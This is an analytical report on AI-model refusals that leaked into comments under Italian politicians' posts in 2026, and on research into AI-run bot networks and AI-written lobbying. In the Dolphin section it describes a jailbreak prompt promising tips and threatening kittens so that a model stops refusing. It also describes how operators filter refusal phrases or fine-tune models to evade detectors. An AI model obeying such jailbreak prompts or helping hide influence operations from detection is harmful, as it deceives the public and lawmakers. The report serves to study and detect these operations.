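The League said that "armies of bots" were polluting democratic debate and asked who was running them. In a statement featured prominently by Sky TG24, its senator Claudio Borghi said that someone annoyed by the League had now given themselves away. In his view, the malfunction had exposed Italians, where others would have blamed Russian hackers. *Commenti social contro Fidanza, Salvini e altri politici* (2026), in the right-wing newspaper Secolo d'Italia, made the same claim that afternoon.

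Matteo Salvini, the League's leader, made the most specific claim. Zazoom's *Social Salvini* (2026), summarising a LaPresse story, reports that he asked the police to find out who was running hundreds of fake profiles. He said these profiles posted insults and attacks on the League's pages and approving comments on the left's.

The main evidence for Salvini's explanation is the AI's refusal to write an insult, which appeared under his own posts. His explanation is also easy to test. If it is right, the accounts that posted refusals should have a history of posting attacks under League posts and praise under left-wing ones. Those comments are public, so the party or a journalist could collect them without waiting for the police.

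The persuasion refusals are hard to reconcile with a network set up to flatter the left. Three of the six MEPs who received them belong to the Democratic Party, the League's main opponent, and such a network would have no obvious reason to press those three about farm amendments.

Borghi's inference about nationality is also weak. A refusal doesn't show where the person who posted it lives, and these refusals were in English. The people responsible may well be Italian, as most people who comment on Italian politicians presumably are, but that doesn't make them an organised group of opponents. The insults on the League's pages don't show that either, since Salvini is divisive and would attract plenty of insults from ordinary critics.

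### Accounts working for the politicians

In the video, Fidanza complained about the suspicion that politicians ran the accounts themselves. Zazoom's *Rivolta dei bot sugli account social dei politici italiani Non posso scriverlo* (2026), a summary of a story on the news site Virgilio, notes that people had already suggested that politicians use such systems.

A politician's staff might buy friendly comments to make a page look popular, or they might pay for accounts that attack rivals in the comments below a post. Paid attacks would explain the refusal to write insults about as well as the League's theory does, since the refusal doesn't name the target.

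Fidanza rejected the idea that politicians had paid for the comments and called those who received them targets. Il Giornale agreed, arguing that politicians would hardly pay for comments and get refusals. That argument doesn't work, because a paying customer would get refusals if the comment generator broke down.

The wording of the persuasion refusals is a much better objection. Fidanza would gain nothing by paying accounts to press him to sign a pledge, and the same goes for the other five MEPs. All six received the comments, which also counts against one of them having paid to pressure the rest. So this explanation can cover the insult refusal at most, and nobody has produced an invoice, a contractor or a former employee to support even that.

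### A lobbying campaign over farm rules

Fidanza blamed a lobbying campaign. He said such campaigns were nothing new and also came as thousands of emails, and that those aimed at MEPs who work on agriculture nearly always came from "ultra-environmentalist" and "ultra-animal-rights" groups. The next day, also in il Giornale, Domenico Giordano suggested that the comments were a coordinated attempt to get the attention of the MEPs who would have to settle the new CMO proposal in committee.

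The list of recipients supports them. Italy has 76 MEPs. Suppose that 15 of them sit on the agriculture committee as members or substitutes. If someone picked six Italian MEPs at random, the chance that all six would come from the committee is

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (76 × 75 × 74 × 73 × 72 × 71) ≈ 0.00002

or about 1 in 44,000. The figure of 15 is only an assumption, but the result would be tiny for any realistic number. The calculation also assumes that Giordano did not simply look at committee members and nobody else. If he did, the list would prove less, although the comments' reference to the CMO proposal would still point to the committee.

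The common market organisation (CMO) is the EU regulation that governs the market in farm products. Among other things, it allows the EU to intervene when prices collapse, sets conditions under which farmers may bargain together, and provides for marketing standards for what a product must be like and how sellers must label it. Separate laws set minimum conditions for keeping farm animals, but the CMO still matters to animal-welfare groups because shoppers can learn from labels how animals were kept. For example, the code on an egg sold in the EU shows whether the hen was organic, free-range, in a barn or in a cage.

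The European Commission drafts changes to the regulation. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on the agriculture committee then propose amendments and vote on them before the text goes to the full Parliament, which negotiates the final version with the national governments. Campaigners who want to change the text have good reason to start with the committee, because its few dozen members decide which amendments go forward. An MEP who signs a pledge promises in advance to take a certain position.

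At least two sets of changes to the CMO were under discussion in 2026, and it is unclear from the comments which set was meant. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs stronger farmer protections and curbs on plant-based ‘meat’ names* (2026) covers the first, which MEPs approved on 16 June by 560 votes to 75, with 25 abstentions. These changes strengthen farmers' position in negotiations with retailers and reserve names such as "steak" and "liver" for animal products. By November, it would have been too late to amend that text.

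The more likely candidate is a proposal that the Commission published in July 2025 as part of its plans for farm policy after 2027. Among other changes, it would allow marketing standards for meat. That would give animal-welfare groups a chance to ask for labels about how farmers keep their animals, though it is a guess that anyone proposed such an amendment in this campaign. The proposal would at least fit Giordano's statement that the committee still had work to do.

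Groups other than animal-welfare campaigners have an interest in these rules. Giordano lists farmers, livestock breeders, cooperatives, the food industry and consumer associations. The word "pledge" is some evidence of a public campaign, because a trade association can usually ask for a meeting instead, but farmers' organisations run public campaigns too.

Fidanza is also not a neutral witness about animal-welfare groups. Agence Europe's *MEPs call for ambitious strategy for livestock farming in Europe* reports that on 18 March the agriculture committee adopted Fidanza's draft report on the future of livestock farming by 40 votes to 8. That makes Fidanza an obvious person for such groups to lobby and gives Fidanza a reason to suspect them first. On 14 November Fidanza based the suspicion on past experience and named no organisation.

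### A protest or a staged failure

Giordano raised another possibility, that users were reposting the refusal as a protest against the filters that stop AI systems from answering political questions. Somebody would have asked a model for a political comment, been annoyed by the reply and deliberately published it, and others would have copied it or automated the posting.

This would explain why real people might knowingly publish a refusal, but not why they chose this one. A protest about AI filters would be more effective if it used a refusal to answer a question most people care about and appeared under the posts of politicians who deal with technology. Members of the agriculture committee have no special power over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models. Some protesters would probably also have added a complaint of their own, but none of the comments printed in the press contains one.

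The other il Giornale article, by Francesca Galici, proposed that someone had deliberately set up the bots to post these messages, so that the bots would appear to be rebelling against their operators. As evidence, Galici cited the many people who had expressed outrage but blamed the wrong party. That reaction shows that the comments were easy to misread, but they would have been just as easy to misread if they had been posted by accident.

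A hoax would explain the insult refusal better than the persuasion refusal. Anyone can understand a bot that declines to insult a party, and the sentence makes either the League's opponents or its supporters look bad, depending on the reader. The longer persuasion refusal, with its pledge and its amendments to the CMO proposal, would be a strange choice for a hoaxer because most readers wouldn't know what it was about. A hoaxer might have used it to discredit a particular farm campaign, but would then probably have included the campaign's name.

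### The accounts that belonged to real users

Fanpage's finding about real users challenges the assumption, in both the League's theory and the first news reports, that the accounts were fake. According to Zazoom, Fanpage also described the comments as a coordinated campaign.

The two findings are compatible, because real people can coordinate their posts. *Manufactured debate*, a European Broadcasting Union investigation into comments on European news pages, quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli on a "gray area" of accounts that are probably real but highly coordinated across platforms. It also describes a more clear-cut case in the comments of Tagesschau, a German news programme. More than 200 accounts posted the same phrase in support of the Iranian government on 24 January, and an analysis of the network found that nearly every account was connected to every other.

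In the Tagesschau case, the investigators' evidence for an artificial network included the repeated phrase, the times of the comments and a map of the connections between accounts. For the Italian comments, the press has published only the repeated phrase.

Refusals probably end up on real people's accounts most often because someone copies a draft by hand. In 2018 Facebook stopped letting outside apps post from personal profiles, so a program would now need the owner's password or something like a browser extension. A hijacked account is also possible, but people who take over accounts in bulk can usually make more money from scams than from posting comments about amendments to farm law.

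The strength of Fanpage's finding depends on how it identified the real users, and Zazoom's summary gives neither their number nor the method. A profile with family photos and ten years of posts is probably genuine, but criminals also sell old accounts and copy other people's photos. The best check would be to write to the account owners. If twenty replied that they had clicked on a petition and pasted the text it gave them, that would largely settle whether real users posted the comments. If they knew nothing about the comments, that would suggest their accounts had been hijacked.

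Even without those details, the finding considerably weakens the League's theory, since Salvini alleged that the profiles were fake. It weakens Giordano's version less, since that already allowed for authentic profiles.

### The animal-welfare petition

On the afternoon of 16 November, the news agency Adnkronos published the report that came closest to naming a source. Pulcini (2026), in *Social, bot fuori uso sotto i post dei politici*, wrote that an analysis had traced many of the bots to an animal-welfare campaign. The headline describes a link to a petition, while the summary below it makes the stronger claim that the campaign is "behind" many of the bots. The comments could be linked to a petition without its organisers having written or planned them.

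The headline and summary don't name the analyst, the organisation or the software, and they include no reply from the campaign. No other outlet seems to have repeated the analysis or checked it independently, so its reliability depends mostly on how the analyst made the connection. There are at least three ways to make it, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

The easiest approach is to compare the refusals with petitions. If a petition asks MEPs to sign a pledge and support amendments to the CMO proposal, and the refusals mention the same pledge and amendments, both are probably about the same thing. A match would show what the comments were about, but not who posted them.

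A better method is to check whether the accounts that posted the refusals also shared the petition or posted ordinary comments containing its arguments. If any did, that would show that supporters of the petition were involved.

The strongest evidence would come from the campaign's page. If the page offers to write a comment for a chosen MEP, an analyst could press the button repeatedly and see whether it returns the same refusal that appeared under the posts. A match would be close to proof that the comments came from the page. It would be important to record the test, because the organisers could fix the page at any time.

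Campaigns also use petitions and pledges differently, asking citizens to sign the petition and politicians to sign the pledge. A typical campaign page first collects a citizen's signature and then suggests a next step, such as writing to an MEP. *One message can protect billions. Will you send it?*, from the Federation of Young European Greens (FYEG), is an example of that next step. It asks readers to write to their Green MEP and encourage them to sign the Uncage The Law pledge, which calls for a rapid revision of EU animal-welfare legislation, rules for each farmed species, and a ban on imports that don't meet European standards.

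Nothing connects FYEG or its partners to the Italian comments, and their pledge concerns welfare legislation, not the CMO. Their page shows only that asking MEPs to sign a pledge is an ordinary campaign method. *Open letter to stop the EU's ban on fake meat labels*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked organisations and individuals to sign a letter against the restrictions on meat names, on the grounds that these could push shoppers towards intensively farmed meat. So animal-welfare campaigners had taken an interest in farm-market rules well before November 2026, but there is no sign that this letter was the petition in the Adnkronos report either.

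The longer refusal is therefore the only clue to what the petition asked of MEPs, if the petition's supporters posted it. It doesn't show what the amendments would have changed.

Even on this limited evidence, the petition is the best explanation of the persuasion refusals. It accounts for the pledge, the choice of committee members and the mixture of parties, because an animal-welfare campaign needs votes from any party that will give them. It also accounts for Fanpage's real users, who would be people who care about animals. A pan-European campaign might well write its instructions in English, which would explain the language of the refusals. The explanation requires only a campaign page or a set of instructions that nobody had tested enough, rather than a secret network.

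Fidanza suspected animal-rights groups two days before the analysis appeared, which adds a little support to the analyst's conclusion. It would add more if the analyst had reached that conclusion without knowing about Fidanza's guess. Fidanza's video was already in the news by then, so the analyst may have started from it.

It would still be unclear who within the campaign was responsible. The organisation might have built the comment generator itself or bought it from a company that supplies many campaigns. It might also have told supporters to ask any chatbot for help, in which case the refusals should vary more, because different models would have written them. Or an enthusiast might have automated the comments without asking anyone. The organisers made a technical mistake if they built or bought the generator, but if an enthusiast acted alone, they may have learned about the comments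 from the newspapers.

### Whether the petition explains the insult refusals

The petition does not obviously explain why a model would decline to insult a party. A badly made list of recipients might include Salvini, who is not an MEP, but the prompt would then request a message asking him to support the pledge, and the refusal would mention persuasion rather than insults.

The campaign could explain the insult comments in two ways, though each has a weakness. Its page may have had a box where supporters could add their own thoughts. If some wrote that the League was a disgrace, the model might have described the request as an insult and declined it. But people would fill in the box differently, so the refusals should differ too, and several outlets described the insult comments as identical. Alternatively, the campaign may have had a second fixed instruction asking for a sharp comment about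 parties that vote against animal welfare, which a cautious model could treat as a request for an insult. This would produce similar refusals under many posts, but there is no other evidence that such an instruction existed.

A company that sells comments to several customers could have sent both kinds of request, one for the animal-welfare campaign and the other for a political client. A single fault in its software would have exposed both at once, which would explain the timing. This is harder to reconcile with Fanpage's finding, unless the company used real people's accounts for the political client too.

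A simpler possibility is that the comments came from imitators. Someone who had seen an AI refuse to write persuasive text may have made up a funnier refusal and posted it under the posts of one of Italy's best-known politicians. Others could then have copied it, which would explain why the comments had identical wording and didn't mention farm policy.

The order of events makes it less likely that the insult refusals began as imitations. Postilla summarises la Repubblica's story of 14 November, one of the first, as about messages that refuse to insult a party. Unless la Repubblica added that detail in a later update, the insult refusals existed before the news coverage. The first imitators would then have had to find the persuasion refusals for themselves, under the posts of MEPs whose work on farm markets few people follow. That is possible, since the comments may have been appearing for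 two days by then. Imitators could easily have added more insult refusals once the story was in the news.

The remaining possibility is an unrelated comment generator, set up by someone who did want insults. The League would then be partly right, because somebody would have been trying to attack a party, perhaps the League, while a separate campaign lobbied MEPs. Two accidents in the same week would be quite a coincidence without a shared cause such as a model update, but less of one if such accidents are common and usually go unnoticed.

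The insult refusals probably came from a second source, but the evidence doesn't strongly favour any one candidate. This is consistent with the Adnkronos report, whose claim covers only "many" of the bots. Comparing the accounts would be the quickest way to test it. If the same accounts posted both types of refusal, one operation was probably responsible for both. If there is no overlap, and the accounts under Salvini's posts have never mentioned animals or farming, the petition almost certainly had nothing to do with the insults.

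The table compares each explanation with the main observations. The last two columns rest on one news report each.

| Explanation | Insult refusal under Salvini's posts | Refusal about a pledge and CMO amendments | MEPs from rival parties, all on one committee | Many accounts belong to real users (Fanpage) | Link to an animal-welfare petition (Adnkronos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts hostile to the League | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
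| Accounts working for the politicians | Fits, if the target was a rival party | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits only if supporters took part | Does not fit |
| Lobbying through fake accounts | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits only in part | Fits, if the campaign used fake accounts |
| Petition supporters using AI-written comments | Fits only with a second, harsher instruction | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
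| Protest against AI filters | Possible | Possible, but an odd choice of text | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Staged failure | Fits | Possible, if the aim was to discredit a farm campaign | Possible, for the same reason | Fits only if real people joined in | Possible, for the same reason |
| Petition supporters, plus a separate source for the insults | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

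## What leaked refusals reveal about automated accounts

Researchers who study bot accounts look for stray refusals, but only as a starting point. When two of them searched for refusals in 2023, most of the accounts they found belonged to people. Some of the first Italian reports treated the November 2026 refusals as proof of fake accounts, including one in Secolo d'Italia with a headline claiming that AI had exposed the fake accounts.

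### The fox8 network

Early versions of ChatGPT often included the words "as an AI language model" when declining a request. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter (now X) for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023.

They then checked 100 of the accounts by hand. About 76 probably belonged to people posting or sharing something ChatGPT had written, and the other 24 were probably bots. If the same proportion held for all 9,112 accounts, about 2,200 would be bots, but because the sample was small, the real number could be anywhere from about 1,500 to 3,000.

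Yang and Menczer used links to separate the bots from the people on a larger scale. Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The sites posed as news publishers but took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered within two days in February 2023. The 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them became the "fox8" network.

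A shared link could still be a coincidence, so the next step was to look at how the accounts behaved towards each other. Each had about 14 followers within the network on average, and few had many more or fewer, whereas in a genuine community a handful of people have a large following and most have very little. The fox8 accounts also replied to each other far more than chance would explain. About 0.2% of possible pairs had a reply between them, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Many of the fox8 accounts used selfies stolen from elsewhere on the internet. Most were over seven years old, so an old account is not necessarily genuine.

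The leaked text also gave some idea of the operator's instructions. Yang and Menczer sorted 1,205 tweets in which the model had identified itself as an AI. In 81% of them, the model declined to write something harmful or hateful, and in 12%, it was asked to do something it couldn't, such as browse Twitter. The 81% can't be taken as the share of all requests that were harmful or hateful, because a hateful request is much more likely to produce a refusal than a harmless one, and the network mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

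The Italian comments have the same bias, since they show only what the model declined to write.

### Political replies on X in 2024

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), published shortly before the US presidential election, describes a network that is a closer parallel to the Italian case. Linvill and Warren, researchers at Clemson University, identified at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 comments, all of them replies to real users. The political replies supported Donald Trump and took sides in five Senate races and one House race, mostly for Republicans. Other replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary fans. Linvill and Warren date the first post to 23 January 2024 in one place and the start of the network to March in another.

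The accounts had very few genuine followers, but their replies appeared under popular posts and typically got several dozen views. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one for every 23 posts.

Linvill and Warren worked out from leaked text which models the operator had used. A reply to Senator Sherrod Brown on 7 May included a statement that its author was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions than most. Dolphin instead leaked notes on how it had followed its instructions. In one it wrote that the tweet, as specified, didn't mention Israel, and in another that it assumed the user wanted a right-wing perspective.

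Some of the leaks made sense only as fragments of a prompt that Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published to stop the model from refusing. The prompt promises a $2,000 tip each time the model obeys and warns that a kitten will die each time it resists. Dolphin still refused occasionally. One posted reply contained a refusal to write a tweet, followed by a claim that this response would save kittens.

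Even with all this, Linvill and Warren could not identify the operator. They thought the number of accounts and the technical skill made a lone enthusiast highly unlikely, and that the choice of targets didn't suggest a foreign government. But a researcher quoted in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) said another network could "easily be the work of just one person". The Italian refusals contain much less information than the Dolphin leaks, so they are even less likely to reveal who was responsible.

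### Detecting comments that contain no refusal

Most AI-written comments contain no refusal, so researchers have also built detectors that judge the writing. Detectors worked badly in 2023. Yang and Menczer tried Botometer, which rates accounts on their profile, behaviour and contacts, and it missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave scores near zero even to tweets whose text showed that a model had written them.

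An OpenAI detector, later withdrawn by the company, did better in a controlled test with equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts. But when Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Very short tweets were part of the problem, since the detector scored even "thank you" and "amen" as AI-written.

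Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if AI-run accounts are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 accounts commenting on a politician's page are AI-run, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the accounts run by people. It would flag 19 AI-run accounts and 49 run by people, so about 72% of its flags would be wrong.

Detectors have improved since then, but so have the models. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about 505,000 English posts on 11 controversial topics such as abortion and Brexit. Some posts came from ordinary models and others from models given extra training (fine-tuning) on up to 2,000 real tweets, which cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. The table shows how often detectors and people correctly judged whether a post was AI-written, where guessing would give 50%.

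| Who or what judged the posts | Posts by ordinary GPT-4o | Posts by fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

An animal-welfare campaign would have little reason to fine-tune a model, so its comments would probably resemble those in the middle column. But the top row is too optimistic for most real cases, because an investigator rarely knows which model to train the detector on.

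*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant recent detector for Italy, trained on 17 languages. The researchers had models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users, based on those users' earlier messages, and trained the detector to distinguish the imitations from the originals. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

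On Trokhymovych and colleagues' own data, the best version of the detector scored 0.97 overall and 0.98 in Italian, but 0.92 on texts of up to 50 characters. On single tweets from the fox8 collection, which the detector had not seen in training, the best score was only 0.72. When the researchers averaged the scores of all the tweets by each account, the best score rose to 0.99, and 20 tweets per account were enough for about 0.97. These methods therefore work well on accounts with a reasonably long history and much worse on a single comment. The fox8 accounts were also easy to detect, since they had exposed themselves and used an early model. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect newer bots to be harder to detect and warn against using the detector to ban accounts automatically.

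Such a detector could help show that some of the Italian accounts are real. An account's average score should look human if a supporter pasted one AI-written comment and wrote the rest personally, but artificial if software writes all the comments. The test would work only for accounts with enough public posts.

People looking for AI tend to mistake real content for it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit group whose members judge whether images and videos are real. The group wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real posts as AI and missed 24 of 119 AI posts. Judging comments is different from judging images and videos, but Italians who had just read about a "revolt of the bots" may have been similarly quick to see bots in ordinary comments.

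### What a refusal leaves open

Searching for refusals finds only the operators whose software fails. All 1,140 accounts in the fox8 study came from the search for the phrase, so each had posted it at least once. The study therefore does not show how many accounts in the same network never did. A researcher could find out by checking how many of the accounts that linked to the three websites had ever posted the phrase. If one in ten had, the network would be ten times as large as it appeared from the refusals alone.

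Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" and predicted that operators would soon filter out typical phrases or switch to models without safeguards. A simple filter takes only a few lines of code, so a politician whose page had no refusals may have received just as many AI-written comments as one whose page did. The Italian refusals also don't show that such comments are common in Italian politics. Linvill told Axios in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that bots were a small percentage of the social media accounts posting about politics. This was an expert's judgement, made two years before the Italian comments.

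Leaked refusals should also come disproportionately from amateurs. An experienced propaganda outfit has good reason to check its output, because exposure could end the operation. A small campaign group that wants to help its supporters write to MEPs has less to hide and may never have thought about refusals. The leaked refusals therefore fit the petition explanation slightly better than a professional network of fake accounts.

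Anyone can also copy a refusal. In the fox8 sample, people posting or sharing ChatGPT's output outnumbered the likely bots by about three to one. The proportion of such people under the Italian MEPs' posts was probably lower at first, but it may well have risen after the news broke on 14 November. Investigators should therefore give most weight to comments posted before then.

Finally, a genuine refusal shows that a model wrote the text, not that a machine owns or operates the account. This matters particularly in Italy because Fanpage reported that many of the accounts belong to real users. The methods that exposed fox8 could easily mislead an investigator here, since real supporters of an animal-welfare petition would naturally share it and may well follow each other. In the fox8 case, hardly anyone had an honest reason to share links to the three fake news sites. A better sign of a bot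 network would be the unnaturally even pattern of followers that Yang and Menczer found.

Even fast posting doesn't prove that an account is automated. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, reported that a quarter of the posts from a bot network in the United States appeared at more than 200 words per minute, too fast for a human user. But a person can paste and post a ready-made 40-word comment in a few seconds, which is well above that rate.

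### What the model's provider can see

The company that runs the model can investigate using the prompts it receives, and it also sees refusals that nobody posts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disclosed a refusal that a search of social media could not have found: ChatGPT had declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

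Prompts can also show whether software is doing the posting. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which the operators of a group of fake personas asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage their interactions on several platforms. Someone who couldn't see the prompts would have to infer the automation from the timing and pattern of the posts.

OpenAI published its most detailed recent example on 8 October 2026, about five weeks before the Italian comments. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had banned.

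The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees wrote much of what the centre published, so a detector of AI-written text would have found little to flag. OpenAI had other evidence, because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Linvill told NPR that they were trying to save themselves work, "but in this case it helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

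The Iranian operators made more use of ChatGPT for publication. They invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish articles and write the covering letters to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces in small outlets around the world. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), they typed their instructions in Persian, though the finished texts were in Persian and English. Readers of an English article could not have known that the instructions were in Persian. One of the invented names had already come to light in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

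A provider's view also has gaps. The Russian operators took credit in their reports for events they had no part in, so OpenAI had to check their claims against public sources. It could not identify who ran the Iranian campaign, which it thought looked like the work of a company for hire. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI also warned that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, in which case each provider sees only part of the work. If an operator runs a freely available model such as Dolphin on their own computer, no provider sees the prompts.

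A provider that still had its records could search them for the text of the Italian refusals. If the requests all came through one customer's API account, a single comment generator probably produced them. If they came from hundreds of separate chatbot users, supporters were probably asking for help with their own comments. The prompts would also show which party, if any, someone wanted to insult. None of the Italian coverage mentions such a search, which would have to be done by the company whose model wrote the refusals.

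## Whether AI-written messages move lawmakers

If the comment generator had worked, the MEPs on the agriculture committee would have found fluent comments under their posts asking them to sign a pledge and back amendments. Those comments might have persuaded the MEPs, made concern about farm rules look widespread to other readers, or buried messages that people had written themselves. The Italian coverage reports no measurements of these effects, so the evidence has to come from other cases.

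### Replies to AI-written letters

The best-known experiment on lawmakers dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on these letters to write new ones. They then emailed 32,398 letters, some by the students and some by the model, to about 7,200 US state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

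The AI-written emails got about two fewer replies per hundred than human-written ones. There was practically no difference on gun control and health care, and on education the AI-written emails did slightly better, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they got about four fewer replies per hundred.

A reply suggests that the office thought a real constituent had written the email. It doesn't show that the legislator read the email, let alone changed position, and an aide may send the same answer to everyone who writes about taxes. The experiment therefore measured whether AI-written emails can pass as genuine, which is only a first step towards persuading a legislator.

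The results are also six years old. One GPT-3 email presented its sender, "Rebecca Johnson", as a single father, and it made at least one legislator suspicious. Current models rarely make such mistakes, but lawmakers now have far more reason to suspect AI. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study how awareness of AI-written messages affects political communication. The gap in reply rates could be larger or smaller today.

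The Italian comments would probably have done worse than the emails even without the refusals. Kreps and Kriner advised offices to be wary of messages with no local detail, and comments in English under an Italian MEP's post don't sound much like a constituent's.

### A close vote in California

Lawmakers may also respond to the number of messages, regardless of their content. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, Canary Media reported. More than 20,000 of the comments against the plan had come from CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that GovTech republished.

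One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the comments could have decided the outcome by swaying one or two members. It is unknown whether they did, because members could have had other reasons to vote no, such as the cost to households.

The authorship of the comments is also in doubt. *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a press release from the environmental group Sierra Club, states that the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, and several said they had never written or authorised the messages sent in their names. A form letter sent in another person's name would be just as misleading, so the use of AI is not the main problem there.

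### What comments do to other readers

Comments under a post also reach people who don't comment themselves. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) tested their effect with a US racial justice organisation by showing its posts to about a million Facebook users. Some users saw a post with no comments, and others saw the same post with two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Real people wrote all the comments.

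Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, and clicks on the link by 15%, compared with posts that had none. Supportive comments had little effect on either measure. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made readers' attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

A campaign may therefore not need hundreds of comments to influence readers if they contradict the post. Criticism of intensive farming under an MEP's photo of a dairy farm might change some minds, although it could also draw more attention to the MEP. A polite request to sign a pledge, left under an unrelated post, would probably have less influence.

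The percentages also make the effect on Facebook sound larger than it was. About 0.25% of users clicked to expand a post with no comments, and comments raised that to about 0.3%. Most people scrolled past, and most people who see an Italian MEP's posts probably do too.

Readers may respond less to an account they recognise as a bot. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from two accounts, one apparently human and the other openly a bot. The awards did not make people more active, but recipients were more likely to write back to the account that seemed human. The researchers avoided politics and used awards rather than arguments, so the experiment is only weak evidence about lobbying.

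### Burying genuine messages

Suppose an MEP's post gets 50 comments that people wrote themselves and 450 from a comment generator. If the MEP's assistant reads 100 at random, only about ten will be from people who wrote their own. The MEP may therefore miss a useful objection even if the generated comments persuade nobody.

Offices can reduce the problem by grouping identical messages. In 2017, the US communications regulator received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them, and one student who supported net neutrality generated 7 million. According to Brookings, only 6% of the comments were unique and just seven texts made up 38%, so the manipulation was easy to spot. A language model can word every comment differently, which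 makes grouping much less effective. The Italian comments were near-identical refusals, so they were as easy to group as those of 2017.

### The EU tobacco consultation

In 2026, the European Commission asked the public about stricter rules on tobacco and nicotine products. It received more than 80,000 responses in a month, while 97% of similar consultations get fewer than 1,000. In late June, the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer reported that AI had written a large share of the responses, and that many of these were made with a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International.

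NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's AI tool* (2026) describes how posters in tobacco shops and codes on the website of IQOS, one of the company's brands, led people to a page called "Your Voice Your Choice". They answered questions about smoking and their policy preferences, and the company's AI tool wrote a first-person response for them to send to the Commission. Users could choose from 12 "important aspects", 11 of which produced arguments against stricter rules. In automated tests, the texts often included arguments the user had not selected, such as the claim that alternative nicotine products are less harmful.

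The journalists ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. It rated about a third of them, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands, as very likely to be entirely AI-written. The number that came from the company's tool is less certain. NL Times reports that researchers linked 370 responses to the tool with high confidence, and that only six of these supported tighter regulation. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* that more than 700 texts were sent with the tool in the Netherlands.

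In a statement quoted by Torbidoni (2026) in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*, Philip Morris rejected the accusation and said users had full control because they could edit the text and decide what to include. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of spreading "fake news" to discredit thousands of citizens. It also told the Dutch press that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and had not steered the responses.

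A tool with 11 negative options out of 12 probably steered some users, especially if it added arguments they hadn't chosen. But the company has a point about control. Unlike in California, there is no accusation in these reports that it used people's names without their consent. People who buy nicotine products also have a reason to oppose stricter rules, so a neutral tool would probably have produced mostly negative responses too.

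AI alone doesn't explain the size of the response either. Even if it wrote 35% of the texts, the higher of the two figures in the press, the other 65% would come to more than 50,000.

Philip Morris's AI campaign against EU tobacco rules may have hurt the company's cause. The Commission condemned the alleged attempts to steer the consultation and said it would consider AI campaigns when weighing the responses. The Dutch advertising watchdog later ruled that the campaign had broken the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. The watchdog based its ruling on the commercial nature of the texts and did not settle whether the company had rigged the consultation.

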